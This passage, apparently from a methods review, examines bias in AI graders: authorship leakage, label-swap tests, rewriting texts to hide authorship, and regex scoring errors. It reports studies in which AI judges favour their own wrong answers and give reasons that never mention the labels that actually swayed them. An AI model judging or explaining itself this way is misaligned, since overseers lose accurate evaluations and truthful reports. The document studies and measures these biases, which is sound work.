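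Timing can't help with an AI grader, because the clues and the result are in the same text. Suppose a strong and a weak model answer the same 100 questions in identical styles, and the strong model's answer is better on 80 of them. A grader that always attributes the better answer to the stronger model will identify the models correctly 80 times. Some of the models that Bai and colleagues tested seem to have reasoned this way when they credited good writing to famous model families.

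A guess of this kind uses only quality, which the grader is supposed to assess. To find out whether anything else reveals the author, researchers can collect guesses on texts of equal quality. If there is an answer key, for example, they could use only the questions that both models got right. If the grader still identifies the stronger model 80% of the time, something other than correctness reveals it, though that could be a real merit such as a clearer explanation.

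Arandjelović proposes instead using the guesses to correct the result, by comparing treated patients only with untreated patients who held the same belief about their treatment. This would be risky with AI graders. If a grader guesses "new prompt" whenever an answer is good, this method would compare good answers only with good ones and bad answers only with bad ones, which could hide a real improvement.

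### Probes, and guesses that are wrong too often

A probe is a guesser that researchers use only to measure leakage. It can be a classifier trained on labelled texts, such as those that identify models by their fingerprints, or a language model that gets no training examples.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) reports an experiment on how AI agents search for information. Xiao and Yu built three collections of short fictional documents with opposing roles, such as supporting the right answer or a wrong one, and used a probe to check whether the wording gave the roles away. For each collection, they showed 100 pairs of texts with opposing roles to Claude Haiku 4.5 and asked which text in each pair belonged to a certain class, without naming the class. They would accept any accuracy between 0.40 and 0.60.

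The probe's accuracy was 0.53 on one collection, 0.59 on another and 0.07 on the third. The 0.07 indicates leakage, because someone guessing by coin flip would almost never get only seven answers in 100 right. Haiku must have detected a consistent difference between the two kinds of text and attached the labels the wrong way round. With the labels swapped, its accuracy is 0.93. Xiao and Yu expected a difference in this collection because they had given the two sides separate vocabularies to classify the agents' searches, and they did not apply their acceptance rule to it.

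Leakage can make guesses either more or less accurate than chance. Arandjelović makes the same point about patients. If a treatment makes people feel worse, they may all conclude that they are in the control group, and their consistent error shows that they have noticed something. When everyone guesses wrong, the James index misleadingly gives 1, its score for perfect blinding. The Bang index gives −1, where 0 would mean chance.

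The two collections that passed may still leak a little. With only 100 pairs, a score of 0.59 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 0.49 to 0.68. A weak probe can also miss leakage that another model would detect, as Llama did on the political analyses that Claude could often attribute.

### From guesses to scores

Guessing accuracy also limits how far the hidden attribute can move the scores. Suppose treated and control texts are equally common and scores run from 0 to 1. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible guesser who sees exactly what the grader sees. Let m₁ and m₀ be the grader's mean scores for treated and control texts.

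Any grader can be turned into a guesser. Take the score it gives a text and guess "treated" with that probability, so that a text scoring 0.7 gets the guess "treated" seven times in ten. This guesser is right about a share m₁ of the treated texts and a share 1 − m₀ of the control texts. Since the two kinds are equally common, its overall accuracy is the average:

(m₁ + 1 − m₀) / 2 = 1/2 + (m₁ − m₀) / 2

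No guesser can beat A, so this is at most A. Rearranging gives

m₁ − m₀ ≤ 2A − 1

The same argument, with the arms swapped, applies when control texts score higher. If even the best guesser does no better than a coin (A = 0.5), the mean scores must be equal. If A = 1, the formula allows any gap between them.

The argument also works in reverse. Suppose a guesser is right 62% of the time. A grader that gave 1 to every text this guesser called "treated" and 0 to every other text would produce a gap of 2 × 0.62 − 1 = 0.24, or 2.4 points on a ten-point scale.

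But the largest gap a grader could produce depends on the best possible guesser, and with ordinary prose nobody can be sure of having found it, so the 62% does not set a ceiling. If somebody later builds a guesser that is right 75% of the time, that would show some grader could produce a gap of 0.50.

If the best guesser were right only 51% of the time, the formula would still allow a gap of up to 0.02, or 0.2 points out of ten. This limit applies to the whole gap, including any part due to real differences in quality.

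But a large leak may do little harm. In the home-repair example, someone who guessed "new prompt" whenever a reply contained "Here's what could go wrong" would correctly identify 60% of the replies written with the new prompt and 98% of the others, or 79% overall. A grader that scored replies only on whether they contained that phrase could therefore produce a gap of 5.8 points out of ten, but the gap in the example was only 0.29. A grader that ignored the phrase would have produced no gap, although the replies would have leaked just as much.

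### Changing the cue and keeping the content

Researchers can test whether a grader uses a cue by giving it a counterfactual pair, two versions of a text that differ only in that cue. Popov's identical documents with different file names are an example. If the scores differ by more than the grader's normal variation, the cue caused the difference.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call a judge cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations stay the same when the cue changes. With X for the texts, C for the cue and r for the judge's ranking, the condition on verdicts is Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X). Their judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by older software that copies out important sentences. Each judge saw the summaries in five set-ups:

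- without labels
- with true labels
- with the labels swapped
- with an impressive badge that carried no information
- with swapped labels that the researchers then corrected

The badge helps separate a reaction to a particular author from a reaction to any label at all. The judges tended to adjust their verdicts or explanations to match both labels and badges.

Labels are easy to swap because they sit outside the text, but changing a cue within the text can also change the content, sometimes by accident. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test of judges in Turkish and English that paired factual answers with false ones written by a language model. A length limit meant for the judges also applied to the model writing the false answers, and it cut some of them to a few words. This produced a statistically robust 32-point difference between languages.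 More data would only have made the researchers more confident in that result, but reading a few of the answers would probably have exposed the mistake.

Rating scales cause a subtler problem because they have a top and a bottom. Suppose a grader marks job applications from 1 to 5 and adds one point for a good reference, whoever the applicant is. The local applicants would otherwise get 3, so a good reference raises them to 4. The foreign applicants happen to be stronger and would get 5 anyway, so a good reference can't raise their marks. Someone looking at the marks could mistakenly conclude that the grader gives credit for a good reference only when the applicant is local.

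*LLM GerryMandering* (2026) uses artificial data to show that rounding scores to whole numbers on a limited scale can create interactions, meaning cases where one attribute changes the effect of another. Before rounding, the effects of the attributes simply added up. After rounding, a test calibrated to raise false alarms 5% of the time detected interactions clearly more often than that in 19 of 20 settings. The paper does not count these detections as errors, because the interactions do exist in the rounded scores. But it would be a mistake to infer that the model weighs the attributes differently for different groups.

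A limited scale can also hide an effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) measures how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment by comparing conversations designed to invite such behaviour with control conversations. Two AI judges scored the same conversations. The first gave the controls an average of 0.289 and the second gave them 1.207. With the first judge's scores, 22 of 24 matched comparisons were statistically significant, but with the second's only 12 were, and eight pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes this to a floor in the second judge's scoring, which left little room to separate the mildest conversations. Both judges still ranked the chatbots in almost the same order, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of any effect.

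Researchers can check whether the limits of the scale explain a change in scores by looking at texts that score well away from either end. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* found that judges gave lower scores when they saw an earlier score. Scores for texts away from the ceiling still fell by an average of 0.23 points on a five-point scale, so the ceiling could not explain the whole effect.

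Another useful test compares a bias with the grader's own inconsistency. *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM* (Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland) found that AI verifiers scored data differently when a model from their own family had extracted it. After adjusting for each verifier's strictness, the difference was smaller than the variation between repeated gradings of the same material, a result that was robust for three of the five extracting models. For a single text, then, such a bias matters less than random variation between runs. But random variation averages out over thousands of texts and a bias does not, so this comparison can't show that the bias is harmless to a group.

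A test that finds no significant difference doesn't prove invariance either, because it may have been too small to detect one. A stronger approach is to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter and test whether the data rule out a difference that large. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* set these margins in advance at 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. The result also depends on which answers the grader is allowed to give, as the résumé comparisons that forbade ties showed.

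### Asking the grader what influenced it

It would be much easier to read the grader's explanation and see whether it mentions the cue. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested how well this works. The researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose between two answers to a question, or between two short stories, and briefly give a reason, using 100 pairs of each kind. They gave each text a false or arbitrary label, such as that a human expert had written it or that it dated from 1950, and then swapped the labels.

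GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when the labels dated it to 2025 and the other answer to 1950, but in only 42% when the dates were swapped. The first answer's share rose from 44% to 62% when the labels attributed it to an expert and the second to an unknown source, rather than the reverse. Some of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 points, which could be chance with 100 pairs. In their reasons, the judges praised qualities such as clarity and completeness and never mentioned a label.

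*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, found exceptions. It tested six judges, all older models by late 2026, with labels that also covered the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Mentions of the source remained rare, at about 2% or less. But when the judges compared factual answers with different dates, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, perhaps because a recent date is an acceptable reason to trust a factual answer.

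How often a model mentions the dates in its reasons reveals little about how much they influence its choices. When the same two models compared stories instead of factual answers, Gemma's mentions of the dates fell from 46% to zero and Qwen's from 57% to 5%. The effect of the dates on their choices fell much less, from 37 to 31 percentage points for Gemma and from 32 to 29 for Qwen. Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories shifted by 71 points, though it never mentioned the dates.

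A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't, so an explanation that mentions the author doesn't prove that the author's name decided the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues therefore look separately at cases where a judge gives the same verdict with false labels as with none, and measure how far its explanation has moved towards the labels.

These judges gave only brief reasons, and nobody asked them directly whether a label had influenced them. Asking might produce more admissions. But to answer correctly, a judge would have to know what verdict it would have given with a different label, and it has seen only one version. Researchers can find out by having the judge grade the same text with the different label.

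Testers still have to decide which cues to vary. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. Language models propose features that might matter, and the system tests whether each one changes the decisions. It then flags the features that change decisions but are not cited as a justification in the deciding model's written reasoning. Across seven models, it found known biases, such as gender and race, and some that earlier work had not identified, including Spanish fluency and formal writing. It can test only features that a language model has proposed, so it could miss a cue that is hard to put into words.

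## Does rewriting the text before grading make the grader blind?

Rewriting a text hides some clues to who wrote it, but no method tested so far hides them all, and one method made graders favour their own answers more. A grader can respond to a text's claims as well as its phrasing, so a rewrite that keeps the claims keeps those clues. Rewriting can also change the quality of the text, which the grader is supposed to measure.

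### From deleting names to keeping only the content

The table shows what five methods, from weakest to strongest, might do to an invented sentence of medical advice. Each row builds on the one above.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| None | As Claude, I'd suggest taking ibuprofen **with food**, since it can irritate an empty stomach. |
| Redaction deletes names | I'd suggest taking ibuprofen **with food**, since it can irritate an empty stomach. |
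| Format stripping deletes layout | I'd suggest taking ibuprofen with food, since it can irritate an empty stomach. |
| Word substitution swaps in synonyms | I'd recommend taking ibuprofen with food, since it can upset an empty stomach. |
| Paraphrase gives all texts one style | Take ibuprofen with a meal, because it may upset your stomach otherwise. |
| Reduction keeps plain statements of content | Ibuprofen can upset an empty stomach. |

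The last version no longer tells anyone to eat.

Redaction does little to reduce self-preference, as the K-Bench results showed. Removing formatting can be worthwhile even if it doesn't hide the author. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, with headings, bold type and similar features. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the five judges chose the Markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Most of these judges would therefore favour a model that formats heavily, whether or not they recognised it.

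### Swapping two words

*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested whether small changes in wording can stop a judge from favouring its own answers. The five judges were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3, all old models by late 2026. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words and gave a short reason for each choice. Each judge then read the passage, the question and two models' answers, and said which was correct.

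Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was right. They showed every pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. A judge's preference for its own answer does no harm when that answer is right. Mahbub and Feng call self-preference harmful when the judge picks its own wrong answer over the right one.

The stronger models were better judges overall but had more trouble with their own mistakes. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of comparisons, although its answer was right in only 66%. Judges were also much more likely to prefer their own wrong answers if they had identified those answers as theirs in a separate test (a correlation of 0.63).

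The researchers then had another model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This made the judges worse at recognising their answers and reduced harmful self-preference. The same happened with four more judges, but the improvement was modest. When its own answer was wrong, Kimi K2 picked the rival's right answer 28.8% of the time before the swap and 32.2% after. Mistral Small improved the most, from 26.8% to 33.5%, but still chose its own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time.

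A judge might reject an altered answer because a clumsy synonym made it worse. To check this, Mahbub and Feng hired 30 people to compare 500 answers with their altered versions, without knowing which was which. Five people judged each pair, and their judgments showed no detectable difference in quality. The swaps also changed verdicts much less when a judge was comparing two other models' answers, so poorer quality can't explain most of the effect.

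But a judge that becomes less inclined to pick its own answer will also pick it less often when that answer is right. Overall accuracy, which includes those cases, rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. The largest drop was 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3.

Changing the style of computer code had a similar effect. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters judged pairs of programs in which their own was wrong and a rival's was right. Another model rewrote code in a different style, and automated tests confirmed that the code's output was the same. Llama 3.3 then picked the right program more often against five of six rivals, and Llama 3.1 against three of six. Neither did worse against any rival, but some of these comparisons seem to involve fewer than ten programs.

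### Paraphrasing the rival's answer

Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased when Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They tried this because, if two synonyms help, removing every difference in style should help more.

Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge favors answers it agrees with. A judge that chose option B because it misread the story will still mark B as correct after any paraphrase that preserves the meaning.

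To test whether a judge is swayed more by its own belief or by its own writing style, the researchers paired each answer with a reason written by the model that hadn't chosen it. Suppose the judge wrongly chose B and the rival correctly chose C. The judge now sees B with a reason written by the rival, and C with a reason written by the judge. It should pick B if belief matters more, and C if familiar writing matters more.

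The two weaker judges picked the right option less often than before, so they seem to have followed their beliefs. The three stronger judges picked it more often, even though this meant rejecting their original choice. Mahbub and Feng take this as evidence that stronger models favour their own writing. A strong model asked to defend the right option may instead find good evidence for it in the passage and be persuaded.

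Shared belief explains why self-preference survives a paraphrase, but it explains less clearly why self-preference increases. The judge held the same belief before the paraphrase, when the difference in style also helped its own answer. Perhaps the judge made the rival's answer less convincing when paraphrasing it, because it disagreed with that answer. The human quality check covered the synonym swaps, not the paraphrases, so it doesn't rule this out.

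A control experiment suggests that hiding authorship could fix only a small part of the problem. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the reading test with three of the five judges. When a judge got a question wrong, they compared how it treated its own answer with how it treated another model's wrong answer to the same question.

On average, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers a 35.3% chance of being the better one, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of the 35.3% would therefore probably remain even if nothing revealed the author. The two smaller judges treated their own wrong answers worse than other models'. The results were consistent when the other model had made the same mistake, so that the belief was the same and only the author differed.

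Roytburg and colleagues reproduced four earlier studies and attribute 89.6% of the self-preference measured across them to judges' general difficulty with questions the judges themselves had got wrong. They did not test DeepSeek-V3 as a judge in the reading experiment, so its self-preference may depend more on authorship than Scout's does.

### When another model rewrites both answers

Paraphrasing worked better when a third model rewrote both answers. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite pairs of answers to open-ended requests in the same "attractive" or "humorous" style. They measured self-preference as how often the judge chose its own answers minus how often a panel of other models chose them. In the attractive style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the humorous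 style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

The different result may come from using an outside rewriter, which has no answer of its own to favor. The tasks also differed. An open-ended request often has many good answers, so style may matter more, and factual disagreement less, than on a reading test.

Rewriting is least likely to help when the grader misunderstands the content. *RealMath-Eval* took 72 student solutions that an AI judge had misgraded by at least two points and rewrote them in a standard format while preserving their logic. The judge was still wrong by at least two points on 88.9% of them. The few improvements may not be due to the rewriting, because the researchers picked the worst errors, and some of those would probably shrink on any second grading.

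### Removing the style, then most of the rhetoric

Zou, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough*, went further by rewriting sentences from peer reviews in two stages. In the first, GPT-4o removed stylistic clues such as "I", hedges, emphatic adjectives and formal transitions, and evened out sentence length. In the second, it reduced each sentence to a plain statement of 12 to 18 words, without recommendations, comparisons or references to numbered tables. For example, "The authors should test more languages" might become "The experiments cover only one language".

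The researchers then tested how well detectors could tell whether the idea in each sentence came from a person, an AI or both. A human idea that an AI had polished still counted as human, so this differs slightly from detecting who wrote the words. The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100, for an existing detector called RACE. The last column gives the score a detector would get by always answering "human", calculated from the number of sentences of each kind.

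| AI that helped write the reviews | Original | Style removed | Reduced to content | Always "human" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 75.9 | 65.9 | 40 |
| Gemini | 90.4 | 75.1 | 66.9 | 51 |
| DeepSeek | 88.7 | 70.6 | 54.6 | 33 |

Each stage removed a lot of information, but the RACE scores stayed well above those in the last column. A detector that Zou and colleagues designed to ignore style scored between 66 and 68 on the fully reduced sentences.

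These scores could understate or overstate how much the rewritten text still reveals about its source. The detectors were trained on the original sentences, and one trained on the rewritten versions might do better. But the researchers left the sentences written by people unchanged, so a detector could have identified some human ideas by noticing that the sentence had not been rewritten.

The ideas themselves also differed, and changing the wording cannot remove that difference. GPT-4o classified 83.1% of the AI's ideas as either generic to the field or already explicit in the paper under review, compared with 39.9% of the human ideas. People drew on outside knowledge, such as earlier research, in 28.0% of their ideas, while the AI did so in 2.7%.

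However, the experiment with story elements in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* showed that clues in the content don't necessarily bias a grader.

### Leaving the text alone

Another approach is to show the judge the original text and tell it which features are stylistic. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built SciStyleExtractor, a small model for use in judging research ideas. It processes the idea first and generates a report on the type of style, how far the style departs from neutral, and how the judge should avoid being swayed. The judge then gets this report along with the idea. They trained the extractor so that a judge using its reports would score ideas much as it would with ideal reports.

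To test it, they took 600 research ideas and made 15 versions of each. Some changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others removed the substance, added a logical flaw or added useful detail. The researchers used three measures:

- **Style sensitivity:** how much scores change when only the style changes. Lower is better.
- **Substance recognition:** how often the judge scores the stronger of two ideas higher.
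- **Resistance to hype:** how often a strong idea in plain language beats a weak one in impressive language.

The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges.

| What the judge received | Style sensitivity | Substance recognition | Resistance to hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea alone | 0.566 | 50.4% | 55.4% |
| An instruction to consider style | 0.581 | 55.1% | 57.1% |
| SciStyleExtractor's report | 0.501 | 75.9% | 89.9% |

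Telling judges to consider style hardly helped. Reports from a strong general-purpose model raised resistance to hype to 85.3% but also raised style sensitivity to 0.999, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

SciStyleExtractor mainly made judges better at recognising substance. Style sensitivity fell by only about a tenth on average, and for Qwen3.5-27B it rose in all three settings, which differed in the background literature the judge received. Low sensitivity alone doesn't make a judge good, because a judge that gives every idea the same score has a sensitivity of zero. One specialised reviewing model came close to doing this, with a sensitivity of 0.078 in one setting and 0% on both other measures.

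Ji and colleagues did not test whether their method reduces self-preference. The styles they used are also much more obvious than a model's slight overuse of "such as". The method doesn't hide anything, so at best it makes scores depend less on style, while the author remains just as easy to identify.

Changing the grading prompt is simpler still, and it can't damage the text because nothing is rewritten. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had judges compare answers on one quality at a time instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%, measured on pairs of answers that two other models had rated about equally good.

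### What rewriting can damage

A rewriter may correct mistakes that the grader is supposed to find. Suppose model A makes an error in 10% of its answers and model B in 30%, and the rewriter fixes half of all errors. The rates in the rewritten answers are then 5% and 15%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. Researchers can check for this by planting known errors in some of the texts and counting how many remain after rewriting. For code they can run tests, as Mahbub and Feng did when they discarded the 2% of cases where restyling had changed a program's output.

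A rewriter may also drop or alter content. Chen and colleagues checked for this by plotting embeddings of one model's answers before and after rewriting, which largely overlapped. This is a weak check, because changing one drug dose would probably barely move an answer on such a plot. A better check is to list the claims in the original and look for each in the new version, then do the reverse to catch additions.

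People can also compare the original and rewritten texts directly. In the SciStyleExtractor study, two annotators checked rewritten research ideas and found the substance intact in 39 of 40 plain paraphrases and the quality unchanged in 38. In the most exaggerated style, the substance was intact in 35 of 40 and the quality unchanged in 33. Researchers should count losses of substance or quality separately for each model, group or condition, because a small loss that falls mostly on one of them can change the result.

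The rewriter's own habits and weaknesses also affect the text. In the peer-review study, GPT-4o's instructions at both stages forbade the passive voice. The share of sentences containing it fell from 13.9% to 3.2% after the first stage, then rose to 8.9% after the second. A rewriter may also work better for some writers than for others. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that models judge answers in European languages more accurately than answers in African ones, and they may also rewrite text in African languages less accurately. Repeating the process with a rewriter from another company would show whether the ranking depends on the choice of rewriter.

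Style is sometimes part of quality. Medical advice has to be clear, and a reply to someone in distress has to be kind. Even the peer-review rewriting removed something useful when it cut references to numbered tables and sections, which help an author find the problem. Comments based on human ideas pointed to something specific, such as a table, an equation or an earlier paper, 23.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for those based on AI ideas.

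Researchers can check whether rewriting has removed anything that earns marks by asking people to score both versions against the rubric without knowing which is the original. If clarity or tone earns marks, one grader can score those from the original while another scores the content from the rewritten version. The grader that reads the original still sees all the clues to its author, but those clues can affect only the marks for clarity and tone.

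## What can a grader that sees very little show about the bias of a full one?

A grader that sees only the final answer can show whether an effect remains when style and reputation can't directly influence the grade. Suppose an AI judge that reads whole solutions gives a chatbot higher physics marks when it uses a new prompt. The increase may come from the judge's bias toward the writing style the prompt produces. If the chatbot's final answers also match the answer key more often, that bias is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

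Such a rule is a grader that sees very little, and it makes many mistakes. It can miss a right answer because of a stray bracket, or pick the wrong number from a long calculation. The mistakes do limited harm if they are equally common with and without the new prompt. If they aren't, the rule can show an effect that doesn't exist, hide a real one, or make a fair judge look biased.

### What an impoverished grader reads

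The simplest impoverished grader is a rule extractor, a program that applies fixed rules. A typical one searches for the words "Final answer:" and compares whatever follows with the key. The search is usually a regular expression, or regex, which describes a pattern of characters. Looser rules count the words an answer shares with the key, or check whether a certain name appears. Xiao and Yu combined a name check with a judge in their experiment on AI agents that search for information. They counted an agent as having adopted a wrong answer if the judge marked its response incorrect and the response contained the wrong person's full name.

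A language model can also be given a narrow grading job. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5 judged only whether each model's final answer matched the key, for example whether 1/2 and 0.5 are the same value, and did not grade the reasoning.

When there is no short answer to grade, a model could grade a list of claims that another program has extracted from the text. For the home-repair chatbot, the list might include "switch off the power" but not the phrase "Here's what could go wrong". Bias can still affect the list, because the program that makes it has to read the full text and may extract more claims from the kinds of writing it is biased toward. The claims can also reveal their author, as the experiments with rewritten peer reviews showed.

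A grader that sees very little can still be a poor check on a particular bias. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) trained a small classifier to decide whether an answer matches an answer key. One version never saw the question, but it still saw the whole answer, including its style. A researcher who suspects a judge of favouring a style needs a second grader that can't see that style.

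### How far apart two graders can be

Suppose the AI judge and the rule both mark every physics solution right or wrong. The experiment has two arms, one with the new prompt and one without it. Within one arm, let a be the share of solutions that only the judge marks right, and b the share that only the rule marks right. The graders agree on all the others, so

judge's pass rate − rule's pass rate = a − b

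Their disagreement rate is a + b, and a − b can't be larger than that in either direction. The two pass rates therefore differ by no more than the disagreement rate. Now let d₁ and d₀ be the disagreement rates with and without the new prompt, and let each grader's gap be its pass rate with the prompt minus its pass rate without it. Then

|judge's gap − rule's gap| ≤ d₁ + d₀

If the rule and the judge disagree on 2% of solutions in one arm and 1% in the other, the improvements they measure between the arms differ by at most 3 percentage points. So if the rule shows an improvement of 15 points, the judge must show one of 12 to 18 points.

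Anyone who has both graders' marks for every solution can subtract one gap from the other. The bound is useful when both graders have marked only a sample, or when a paper reports how often they agree but not each grader's results. If the arms are the same size, d₁ + d₀ is twice the overall disagreement rate.

This is arithmetic, so it holds for any two graders that mark the same texts right or wrong. But it limits only how far the two can differ, and they may share a mistake, which formatting could cause. Most of the judges in *Judging the Judges* preferred an answer in Markdown to the same answer in plain prose, and a rule also finds an answer more easily when it is on its own line. A prompt that only made solutions tidier might therefore raise both graders' marks, and their agreement would then not be evidence that the physics had improved.

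### Correcting for the rule's mistakes

To estimate the true improvement, a researcher needs to know how often the rule is wrong. Its sensitivity is the share of right solutions that it marks right, and its specificity is the share of wrong solutions that it marks wrong. If p is the true share of right solutions in an arm, the rule's pass rate is

p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

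true gap = rule's gap / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose 50% of the solutions are right with the new prompt and 30% without it, and the rule has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95. With the prompt, the rule passes 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.05 = 42.5% of solutions. Without it, the rule passes 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 27.5%. The rule's gap is 15 points, and dividing by 0.75 (0.80 − 0.05) gives the true gap of 20 points.

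If the judge shows a gap of 24 points, it exaggerates the improvement by 4. A researcher who forgot the correction would compare 24 with 15 and put the judge's bias at 9.

The calculation goes wrong if the rule's sensitivity differs between the arms. For example, the new prompt might lead the chatbot to state its final answer more clearly, so the rule misses fewer right answers. In every row of this table, the true gap is 20 points, the gap in the judge's grades is 24, and the researcher assumes a sensitivity of 0.80.

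| Sensitivity with the prompt | Sensitivity without it | Rule's gap | Corrected gap | Judge's apparent bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 15 | 20.0 | +4.0 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 19 | 25.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 11 | 14.7 | +9.3 |

The judge's marks are the same in all three rows, but its bias seems to disappear in the second and more than doubles in the third.

A difference in sensitivity changes the rule's gap by that difference multiplied by the average share of right solutions. Here that is 10 points × 40%, or 4 points. If the prompt did nothing and 40% of solutions were right in both arms, the rule would still show an improvement of 4 points. A judge biased towards the new style might show an improvement too, so both graders could show an effect that doesn't exist.

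The example also shows how loose the disagreement bound becomes when a rule makes many mistakes. Suppose the judge errs only with the new prompt, where it passes wrong solutions that make up 4% of the total, and the rule fails all of them. The graders then disagree on 16.5% of solutions with the prompt and 9.5% without it. The bound allows their gaps to differ by 26 points, but they actually differ by 9. Most of the disagreement comes from right answers that the rule missed, and much of this cancels out when the two arms are compared.

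### Rules treat models differently

A rule often misgrades some models far more than others. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a report on a European language model, tests this on three other models. The prompts told the models to finish with the words "the answer is X". A regex, a panel of three AI judges and a person then marked the same answers to 100 questions from each of four tests. The table gives the percentage marked right on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

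| Test | Model | Regex | AI judges | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 88.7 | 89 |
| MMLU | Qwen 3 32B | 79 | 84 | 85 |
| MMLU | Gemma 3 27B | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| GSM8K | Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 92.3 | 92 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 3 32B | 59 | 90 | 90 |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 27B | 82 | 93 | 93 |

On MMLU, Gemma scored one point higher than Qwen when the regex graded the answers and five points lower when the person did. On GSM8K, Gemma led Llama by 25 points with the regex and by one point with the person. Gemma had followed the required format more strictly, and the regex often missed answers that the other models had put in bold, italics or a box.

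Compared with the regex, the AI judges favoured Llama over Gemma by about 24 points on GSM8K. The person's marks show that the judges were right, so trusting the regex would have meant wrongly accusing them of bias. One of the three judges was a Qwen model, so some favouritism towards Qwen was possible. But across all four tests, the judges' average was within 2 points of the person's mark for every model, a difference that could easily be chance with 100 questions.

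Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found similar distortions across 36 models and 15 tests. They took their reference marks from a large AI judge, which matched 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. On multiple-choice tests, a regex understated Qwen 3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and overstated Gemma 3 4B's by 0.3. As a result, Qwen fell about 18 places in the ranking and Gemma rose about six.

Checking how often the regex finds an answer would have revealed almost nothing in Qwen's case, because missing answers accounted for only 0.5 of the 23.8 points it lost. The rest were lost when the program compared the answer it had found with the key. A comparison that demands an exact match could fail, for instance, if the model wrote "B, the mitochondrion" and the key contained only "B". Llama 3.3 70B on mathematics, however, lost 29.0 of its 30.4 points to missing answers.

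This also explains why a common fix helps so little. When the researchers used their trained classifier only where the regex found no answer, accuracy on multiple-choice tests rose from 88.8% to 90.5%. It reached 97.7% when the classifier marked everything.

### When the rule has to guess

A program also needs an instruction for responses that contain no recognisable answer. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined how eight published tests of models that interpret images handle these responses in their official scoring code. Some programs choose an option at random. Others choose the option whose spelling is closest to the response, however slight the resemblance.

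One of the tests, MMAD, includes questions such as whether an industrial part is defective. A model replied "The object is a nail", which answers neither yes nor no. The official program matched this reply to "Yes" by comparing letters and marked it correct.

Hasan and Lwowski marked the same stored MMAD responses twice, once using the official guess for unreadable responses and once counting them as wrong. Guessing raised the accuracy of Pixtral 12B from 44.4% to 65.6% and that of Llama 3.2 11B from 52.2% to 74.1%. It made no difference to three other models, which always replied with a letter. A comparison of all five that used the guess would therefore favor Pixtral and Llama by more than 20 points.

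A grading program can also score a model too low. On PMC-VQA, a medical test, the official program lowered Llama's accuracy by 19 points. It applied its spelling match to every response, and on about a quarter of the questions it replaced a right answer that it had already read correctly. On ScienceQA, a test of school science, the program accepted "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms, and marking the remaining unreadable responses wrong, raised Llama's accuracy from 44.8% to 74.3%.

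Counting unreadable responses as wrong is safer than guessing, but it also introduces bias. People read 110 of the MMAD responses that contained no letter and found that 17% gave the right answer in words, such as "No." A rule that accepts only letters would mark these correct answers wrong.

A rule can misread answers even when a model follows the format perfectly. A version of Qwen3-VL that reasons before answering always gave a letter on MMAD, so the program never had to guess. But the model repeated the options while it reasoned. Its score was 78.4% when the program kept the last letter in the response and 68.9% when it kept the first. MMAD's published code includes both versions of the program. A prompt that asks a model to think aloud could change a rule's error rate in the same way.

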